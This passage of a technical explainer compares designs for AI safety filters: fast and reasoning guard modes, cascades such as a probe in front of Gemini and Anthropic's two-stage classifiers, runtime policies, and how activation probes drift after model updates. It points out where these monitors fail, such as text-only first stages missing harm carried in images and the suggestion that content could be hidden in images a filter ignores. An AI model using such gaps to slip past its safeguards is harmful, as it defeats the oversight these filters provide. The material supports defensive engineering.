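| Mode | Seconds | Images | Image and text | Text requests | Text replies | Changed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.43 | 90.6% | 90.2% | 87.4% | 87.7% | 72.0% |
| Hybrid | 0.67 | 91.0% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 73.8% |
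| Slow | 7.28 | 91.2% | 91.0% | 87.9% | 87.0% | 74.2% |

Slow mode takes 17 times as long as fast mode. It scores less than a point higher on images, combined items and text requests, and almost a point lower on replies. Its largest gain, about two points, is on changed policies. Hybrid mode achieves most of that gain and takes a quarter of a second longer than fast mode. These times are averages over the items in each mode, so they don't show how much longer an image takes than a sentence.

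These timings give a rough estimate of how often the hybrid guard continued to the reasoning step. If stopping early takes as long as fast mode and continuing takes 7.28 seconds, an average of 0.67 seconds means that about 3.5% of items went on to reasoning. If stopping early took no time, the share would be about 9%. The true share is probably between the two.

The savings depend on the guard's confident first labels being right. If a confident label is wrong, the check ends without correcting it, and *SingGuard* warns that the confidence may be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar content. Stopping early also leaves a reviewer with a label but no category.

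Even when the guard goes on to reason, its reasoning may simply justify its first label. The developers tried to prevent this during reinforcement learning by basing the reward on the final answer, with 0.8 for the correct label and 0.2 for the correct category, and excluding the first token from the update. The training could then favour reasoning that corrected a bad first label, without changing that label to suit the reasoning.

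The choice of mode matters more for long documents. If each page takes the average time, such a guard takes about 9 seconds to check a twenty-page scan page by page in fast mode, and 146 seconds in slow mode.

### How a cascade saves compute

Hybrid mode saves output within one model. A cascade extends the idea to two filters. If the first costs c₁ per item, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of the items, the expected cost per item is

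C = c₁ + e × c₂

If the first filter uses 1 unit of computing per item, the second uses 50, and 5% of items are escalated, the cascade uses an average of 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 units per item. Sending every item straight to the second filter would use 50. The cascade uses less computing as long as the first filter escalates fewer than 98% of items.

The first filter escalates items instead of blocking them, so its false alarms use extra compute but do not block harmless pages. The developer can therefore set a low threshold and use a fairly weak model. In the simplest cascade, the system flags an item only if both filters flag it, so the combined false-positive rate is no higher than that of either filter alone.

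The savings in delay are less dependable. Most items go through only the first filter, but an escalated item goes through both, which takes longer than going straight to the second. A search that returns ten pages must wait for the slowest one. If 5% of pages are escalated, independently of each other, the chance that at least one of the ten needs the second filter is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For twenty pages it is about 64%. The average computation per page can therefore be low while many users still wait for the second filter.

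### A probe in front of Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade from their ten-token window probe and a prompted Gemini model. The cascade passes inputs with a probe score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends only the rest to the Gemini model.

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a prompted model, so c₁ is close to zero and nearly all the cost comes from escalated inputs. When the probe deferred to Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of inputs, the overall weighted error was lower than for either alone. The paper also reports that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. If escalated inputs are of average length, the formula gives about one-fiftieth of Flash's cost when 2% of inputs are escalated and about one-twelfth when 8% are, so the two results probably come from different settings of the same cascade.

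Sending even more inputs to Flash eventually increased the error, possibly because the probe is more accurate than Flash on inputs where the probe is confident. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of cost, even though the cost figures exclude the tokens Pro writes while reasoning.

The large reduction in computing is more certain than the small reduction in error. The error bars are wide, and most overlap. The team also swept the thresholds and plotted the results on its test data, which may make the cascade look slightly better than it is, though the team argues that this matters little because only one parameter varies.

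### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the compute needed for the filters that protect its Claude models from requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's earlier published system used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. It increased the compute needed to serve the model by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

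The team first replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the request that led to it. It checks the reply in batches of tokens while the model is still writing, and it reuses stored computation from earlier in the conversation instead of reprocessing everything for each batch. The team's implementation used about 50% more computation than the original pair.

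The next version was a cascade. A smaller classifier, at about a third of the cost of the second, checked every exchange and escalated about 10%. In units of the second classifier's cost,

C = 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%, which matches the share in the paper. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The newer, more efficient second classifier would have reduced compute threefold by itself, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. The formula gives 2.3, so the rounded inputs are roughly right but somewhat optimistic.

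At this point, halving the escalation rate to 5% would have reduced total compute by only about 12%, while halving the first stage's compute would have reduced it by 38%. The final version reduces first-stage compute by using a linear probe as the first stage. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier.

| System | Compute, with the exchange classifier as 1 |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.67 |
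| Exchange classifier | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.19 |
| Cascade with probes | less than 0.03 |

If the earlier system's 23% overhead is a fair starting point, the final version adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to serve the model. In a shadow deployment, where a system scores real traffic without acting on it, the final version flagged 0.05% of exchanges. That is 500 flags per million exchanges, compared with 3,800 refusals at the earlier rate.

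Both companies tested their cascades on text, with a narrow set of hazards and mostly ordinary requests. A cascade could send far more items to the second stage when filtering web pages that report on or warn about a harm. If 30% of pages escalated instead of 5%, the cascade whose stages use 1 and 50 units of computing would average 16 units per page instead of 3.5. A developer should measure the escalation rate on the actual collection before setting a computing budget.

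### What a text-only first stage lets through

Harmful content that the first stage passes never reaches the second, so the cascade's recall cannot exceed the share of harmful items that the first stage flags or escalates.

This is a serious problem if the first stage processes only text, as the cheapest filters do. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 harmful pages. On 600 of them the harm is in the body text, and on 400 it is in a picture, a recording or a combination of formats. A text-only first stage escalates 98% of the first group. It escalates only 5% of the second, the same as for harmless pages, because the text on those pages looks ordinary. The second stage is a unified guard that catches 90% of the harmful pages it receives. The cascade then catches

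600 × 0.98 × 0.90 + 400 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 529 + 18 = 547

or 55%, compared with 90% if the unified guard checked everything. The developer has paid for a multimodal guard and has close to the coverage of a text filter. Neither the compute bill nor the false-positive rate would reveal the problem, since both look excellent.

One remedy is to escalate every page that contains a picture, audio or video, which raises recall to about 89% in the example. If 40% of all pages contain such material and 5% of the rest escalate as before, the escalation rate becomes 43% and the computing required rises from 3.5 to 22.5. That is still less than half the computing needed to send everything to the guard. However, nearly every real web page has a logo or an icon, so the developer would need a rule for ignoring decorative images, and anyone who learned the rule could hide content in an image that it ignores.

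Adding a lightweight image filter to the first stage helps catch pictures that are harmful alone. To catch joint risk, the first stage also has to process the formats together, as a small multimodal guard or a probe on a multimodal answering model can. *SingGuard*'s hybrid mode avoids the problem by giving the same model the text and images before it decides whether to stop. Stopping early shortens its output without reducing what it checks.

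A chain's first stage can also limit which languages it handles. The fastest Opir model is trained only on English. Its multilingual counterpart takes about 70% longer on a 1,024-token input and was trained on 23 languages, including Portuguese but not Thai or Hausa. A developer who chose the first stage for speed alone could end up screening every Thai page with a filter that has little ability to classify it.

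### When a large model is wasteful

A unified guard should take about as long to check plain text as a text-only guard of the same size that writes the same amount, because its image encoder runs only when there is an image. Using a model that is larger, or writes more, than the text requires wastes computing. In Zhao and colleagues' measurements, the multimodal Llama Guard 4 took 2.5 times as long as the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, but the text-only PolyGuard-Qwen took longer than either.

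How much this matters depends on the mix of traffic. If a share p of items is plain text, and the unified guard costs b on such an item while a text-only guard costs a, then sending the plain text to the smaller guard saves

p × (b − a)

per item on average. Take a million items and the times measured on the A100, 0.279 seconds for Llama Guard 4 and 0.111 for Llama Guard 3. If 90% of the items are plain text, the smaller guard saves about 42 processor hours. If only 10% are, it saves less than 5. These hours assume that the processor handles one item at a time. Processing items in batches would reduce both the totals and the savings.

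Routing by format also misses less than a text-only cascade, because every page with a picture or a recording still goes to the unified guard. The router only has to check whether a page contains anything besides text, not whether the page is harmful. It can still make mistakes, for example with a PDF whose text layer hides a scanned page.

For a small service, the savings may not justify a second model. At 10,000 items a day, Llama Guard 4 would need about 47 minutes of processor time, so a dedicated A100 would be idle 97% of the day. A smaller text guard would only increase the idle time, unless it let the developer rent cheaper hardware. Low use is also a drawback for a chain with a separate model for every format. If one page in a hundred contains audio, a speech recogniser that stays loaded will be idle most of the time, and one that loads on demand will add its start-up time to the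 slowest branch. A frontier-model judge billed by the token has no idle cost, so it can be the cheapest option at low volume even if each verdict costs far more.

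## Which design is easier to keep up to date?

A safety system may need updating when an operator adds a rule, users bring a new language or file format, or a developer upgrades the answering model. A new rule is easiest to add to a guard that takes its policy as input. A chain is easier than a unified model to repair one part at a time. Activation probes use the least computing, but they depend most on the answering model, and upgrading it can multiply their false alarms.

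| Change | Filter chain | Unified guard model | Probe on the answering model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule | Update every filter that the rule affects | Edit the policy text, or retrain if the categories are fixed | Train on new labelled examples |
| New language | Add a translator or filter, and check the other converters | Test first, then retrain if necessary | Test first, then retrain if necessary |
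| New file format | Add a converter and set thresholds for its output | Unpack the file; a new modality needs a new base model | Test any format that the answering model already accepts |
| New answering model | No retraining | No retraining | Reset the threshold, and often realign or retrain |

All of these changes require retesting. A frontier-model judge is like a unified guard that takes its policy as input, but most developers can edit only its prompt.

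### Rules supplied at run time

Suppose a health agency warns against giving a supplement to infants, and an operator wants to block pages that recommend it. In a chain, the developer could add the supplement's name to the text filter's list of banned terms. An image filter with fixed categories would need retraining on labelled pictures of the supplement.

A guard with a run-time policy, such as *SingGuard*, takes the active rules along with the content and names the rule that the content breaks. To cover the supplement, the developer adds a sentence about it to the rules and retrains nothing. Removing a rule also requires no retraining, and content that breaks only that rule should then pass.

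A guard may not follow the policy in its prompt if it has learned to connect certain content with a fixed label. To weaken that association, SingGuard's developers relabelled the same items under edited policies, so that an exemption could change an item's label from unsafe to safe and a broader rule could do the reverse. They also varied the order, wording and number of rules.

They then tested the guard on 2,000 items, 500 for each kind of policy change:

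| Policy change | Correct verdict | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, slow mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the broken rule with another that the content also breaks | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Adds a rule that makes safe content unsafe | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Removes the rule that unsafe content broke | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Adds only irrelevant rules to safe content | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |

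SingGuard's average accuracy was 0.7415, compared with 0.6465 for Qwen3-VL-8B, but SingGuard still got about a quarter of the cases wrong. It missed 43% of the items that a new rule had made unsafe, which is the most important case for the supplement rule. Its advantage over Qwen3-VL-8B comes entirely from flagging more items. Across the four groups, SingGuard's recall was 66%, compared with 45% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and its false-positive rate was 18%, compared with 16%.

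GuardReasoner-VL, a guard trained on fixed categories, averaged 0.6120 on this test. Safety training can therefore leave a guard worse at following new rules than a general model. Qwen3-32B-Thinking, a larger general model, reached 0.7085, so a developer with enough computing power could get most of SingGuard's benefit from a prompt. *SingGuard* also warns that unclear or conflicting rules can cause inconsistent verdicts, so someone has to maintain the policy's wording as carefully as code.

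Written reasoning doesn't reliably help with custom policies either. NVIDIA tested Nemotron 3.5 on two collections of them, Dynaguardrail and COSA:

| Collection | Policy area | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynaguardrail | Safety | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Dynaguardrail | Finance | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Dynaguardrail | Tax | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Dynaguardrail | Prompt injection | 0.90 | 0.88 |
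| COSA | Game development | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| COSA | Public prosecutor | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| COSA | Book publisher | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| COSA | Arabic language learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| COSA | Film production | 0.86 | 0.73 |

The average score was 0.85 both with and without reasoning, but reasoning raised the game-development score by 11 points and lowered the film-production score by 13. A developer should test both modes on each new policy instead of choosing one for all of them.

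Developers can supply rules at run time without using a unified guard. *Shieldstral* reports that on a test of unfamiliar policies, the text-only gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 94.1% and the Shieldstral model had 91.3%. A chain that converts everything to text could use gpt-oss-safeguard as its last step, so the developer would edit each rule in one place. However, gpt-oss-safeguard takes time to reason, and captions omit details.

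### What retraining can break

Editing the policy won't help if the guard can't recognise the content that a new rule describes. The developer then has to retrain the guard, which can change verdicts unrelated to the rule.

Shieldstral's developers measured such a side effect when they added training examples that a language model had written for narrow harm categories. They tested the guard on categories from a separate list. Each question asked whether a text belonged to a particular category, and the text came from either that category or a neighbouring one. For example, the guard might be asked whether a text about kidnapping belonged to the physical violence category, and the correct answer was "no".

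| Version | F1, new categories | Precision | Recall | F1, Aegis v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 61.1% | 90.8% | 46.0% | 88.5% |
| Public and generated data | 84.4% | 75.9% | 95.0% | 87.1% |
| Merged model | 88.7% | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.0% |

The precision and recall columns refer to the new categories. The generated data raised F1 on those categories by 23.3 points but lowered it by 1.4 points on Aegis v2, an established English test. The developers then merged three sets of model weights, weighting the version trained with the generated data at 60%, the version trained without it at 30%, and a general instruction-following model at 10%. This recovered 0.9 of the 1.4 points and improved the score on the new categories.

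The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that the version with generated data wrongly answered "yes" to about half of the items whose correct answer was "no", compared with about 8% before. After merging, the rate was about 13%. A developer who checked only F1 would have seen a big improvement and missed that the guard had become poor at distinguishing neighbouring rules.

The same language models wrote this validation set and the generated training data, so the gains may partly reflect a shared style. The final model scored 91.3% on a test set that different models wrote, which makes the overall improvement more credible. The comparison doesn't cover images or languages other than English, where retraining could also have changed results.

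Replacing one component of a chain has a more limited effect. On the Portuguese page, a new OCR engine changes the results for the scanned table and the diagram's labels, but not for the body text, the narration or the pictures. With the rates assumed earlier, increasing the OCR step's recall from 92% to 98% would raise recall for harmful passages in the table from 77% to 82%.

The new engine can still make the text filter's threshold unsuitable. If the developer set the threshold for scans using the old engine's garbled output, cleaner text may raise the scores of both harmful and harmless pages. A scanned news report about a poisoning might pass while its key words are misspelt, then be flagged once the new engine reads them correctly. The developer has to check the threshold even though the text filter hasn't changed.

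### New languages and file formats

To add Galician to a chain, a developer needs a Galician filter or a translator, along with OCR and speech recognition that support the language. The developer also needs to retest the language detector, because Galician resembles Portuguese and the detector may now send some Portuguese pages to the wrong filter.

The developer of a unified guard should first test the existing model on the new language, because training in related languages sometimes carries over. If the results are poor, retraining requires new examples, and any machine-translated ones need checking. *SingGuard* rechecked every translated example against the policy, because translation can weaken the harmful intent or change the correct label. After retraining, the developer should also retest the languages the model already covered.

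A new file format is easier to support if it contains only modalities the system already handles. An e-book holds text and pictures, so either design can check it with existing filters once software has unpacked it. Adding audio to a unified text-and-image guard is much harder, because the developer needs a base model with an audio encoder and training examples with sound. In a chain, the developer can add a speech recogniser and an audio filter without changing the image filter.

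New formats also bring software dependencies. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard*, a documentation page for a library that runs many guards through one interface, gives two reasons for not supporting Llama Guard 4. The library doesn't list the guard's image software, Pillow and torchvision, among its optional packages. Its interface for this family of guards also accepts only text, so users couldn't send images to Llama Guard 4 even if they installed those packages. The library does support the text-only Llama Guard 3, but a developer upgrading from it to Llama Guard 4 would have to change the surrounding software as well as the model.

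NVIDIA's installation instructions for Nemotron 3.5 specify one version of PyTorch and narrow ranges for three other packages, including Pillow, which opens image files. If a security fix for Pillow came in a version outside that range, the developer would have to test whether the guard still worked with it. A chain usually has more packages, but each component can run in its own container with the versions it needs. Hosted filters avoid local package conflicts, but the supplier can update or retire a model before the developer is ready to retest.

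### One component, but just as many tests

To screen typed text, scans, speech and captioned pictures in 12 languages, a chain with a separate text filter for each language needs 15 components: 12 text filters, an OCR engine, a speech recogniser and an image filter. A chain that translates everything into English needs five, because one translator and one English filter replace the 12 text filters. A unified guard that accepts all four forms of content is a single component.

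The number of combinations to test is the same in each case:

12 languages × 4 forms of content = 48

A single network can do well on Thai text and English scans but still fail on Thai scans, so each combination of language and form of content needs its own test. Twelve languages and four forms of content make 48 combinations. Testing each with 100 harmful items takes 4,800 items, and if true recall is 90%, each estimate has a standard error of three points. For a false-positive rate of about 1%, testing 1,000 harmless items per combination gives a standard error of about 0.3 points and takes 48,000 items. A thirteenth language adds four combinations, and a fifth form of content adds 12. Testing for risks from two forms of content together adds more. Four forms make six pairs, so testing every pair in all 12 languages adds another 72 combinations, even if both halves are always in the same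 language.

Published tests leave many combinations of language and content type untested. *Shieldstral* reports text results in up to 28 languages but image results only in English, which covers at most 29 of 56 combinations.

The designs differ in how many tests a developer must repeat after an update. If the chain has a separate Thai text filter, replacing it affects only the four Thai combinations, whereas retraining a unified guard can affect all 48. A chain loses this advantage when most of its branches share a component. For example, if a chain translates everything into English, replacing its English filter also affects all 48 combinations.

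### When the answering model changes

Guards that check the content itself need no retraining when a developer upgrades the answering model, but the developer still has to check for new gaps. If the new model accepts audio and the guard doesn't, recordings may reach the model unscreened. If the upgrade also changes the model behind a prompted judge, the developer has to test the judge again, since Mendu and colleagues' prompt worked far better on GPT-4o than on Gemma 2.

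Probes are much more fragile. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then changed the models without updating the probes. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, but in only 1% to 3% after quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less numerical precision. Probes for private information degraded most, while those that separated unsafe prompts from similar-looking safe ones were fairly stable.

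New probes trained on the changed models recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that the information was still in the activations but in a different direction. Duan could often correct this without labels by running the same texts through the old and new models and fitting a map between the two sets of activations. In one set of experiments, this realignment repaired all 111 cases that needed it, as measured by AUC.

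However, a probe can keep its AUC and still become unusable at its old threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless pages follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises every page's score by 1.3, harmful or harmless, the same threshold flags about 15% of the harmless pages. AUC doesn't change, because the pages are still ranked in the same order.

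Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that a model update can shift the false-positive rate of a guardrail probe that is itself left unchanged. They set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate and measured the rate again after public model updates. The rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, with the largest increase from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one comparison it fell by at least half, making the filter more permissive. AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in every comparison, so a check based on AUC would have missed these shifts.

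The developer can fix this problem simply by scoring a stored set of harmless prompts with the updated model and choosing the threshold that 1% of them exceed. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report this repair, it returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target without new labels. For screening documents, the stored set should contain pages, scans and languages like those in the collection, because a threshold set on English chat may be wrong for scanned Thai reports.

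A developer should reset a probe's threshold after realigning it, then use labelled harmful examples to check recall. In Shire and Kim's tests, the false-positive rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with one method of fitting the realignment map, and in 13 of 27 with another.

There is some evidence that probes can still work after larger model changes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to later versions made by instruction tuning or distillation. On a set of prompts with alarming words, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than a text-only classifier's. On another set, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. So the probes still ranked prompts usefully, but they would need better thresholds and probably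 better training before anyone used them to block pages.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its angular distance from the activations of a fixed set of anchor prompts. An update that rotates the whole space of activations changes the raw coordinates but not these angles. The developer has to run the anchors through the new model, but may not need to train a new probe.

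If the new model's activation vectors have a different length, an ordinary probe won't work with them. The developer must choose a layer, collect activations for the labelled examples, train a new probe and set its threshold. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This reduced test error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points, much less than choosing a better design did. A team that already has a good design could probably train far fewer versions after each upgrade. All of these update tests used text, so they don't show how well a probe for scans or recordings would work after an upgrade.

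### Finding the cause of a wrong verdict

A unified guard gives a reviewer no OCR output or transcript to check, but the reviewer can recover some of this information by typing out a harmful passage that the guard missed in a scan and submitting it as text. If the guard flags the typed version, it probably failed to read the scan. If it passes the typed version too, the problem is more likely to be the policy or how the guard interprets it.

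Guards differ in how much detail they return about a decision. Mozilla.ai's interface for Llama Guard 3 returns the verdict, the violated category codes and the model's raw text, but no score and no indication of which passage triggered the verdict. Shieldstral returns a score for one question, so a developer can find out which rule was violated by asking about each rule separately, which takes one run per rule. SingGuard's slow mode gives evidence for its decision on each rule, which makes a badly worded rule easier to find. The reviewer can confirm that the rule is at fault by deleting it and running the check again, which is safer than trusting the written reasoning.

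Nemotron 3.5's reasoning can also identify the relevant part of a policy. In NVIDIA's example, a user asks about supplements for lowering cholesterol, and the reasoning cites the policy's permission for general health advice. More than half of the reasoning is then about how to format the answer. Operators who store such explanations for audits may find much of the text irrelevant to the verdict.

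A probe returns only a number. If that number is the highest average over any short window of text, software could record that window and show its words to a reviewer. The reviewer would then know which passage produced the score, but would not be told which rule it broke.

The cause of an error also affects how hard it is to fix. With a unified guard, the developer can reword a misunderstood rule in minutes, but if the guard can't read small Thai print, the developer has to retrain it or put an OCR engine back in front of it.
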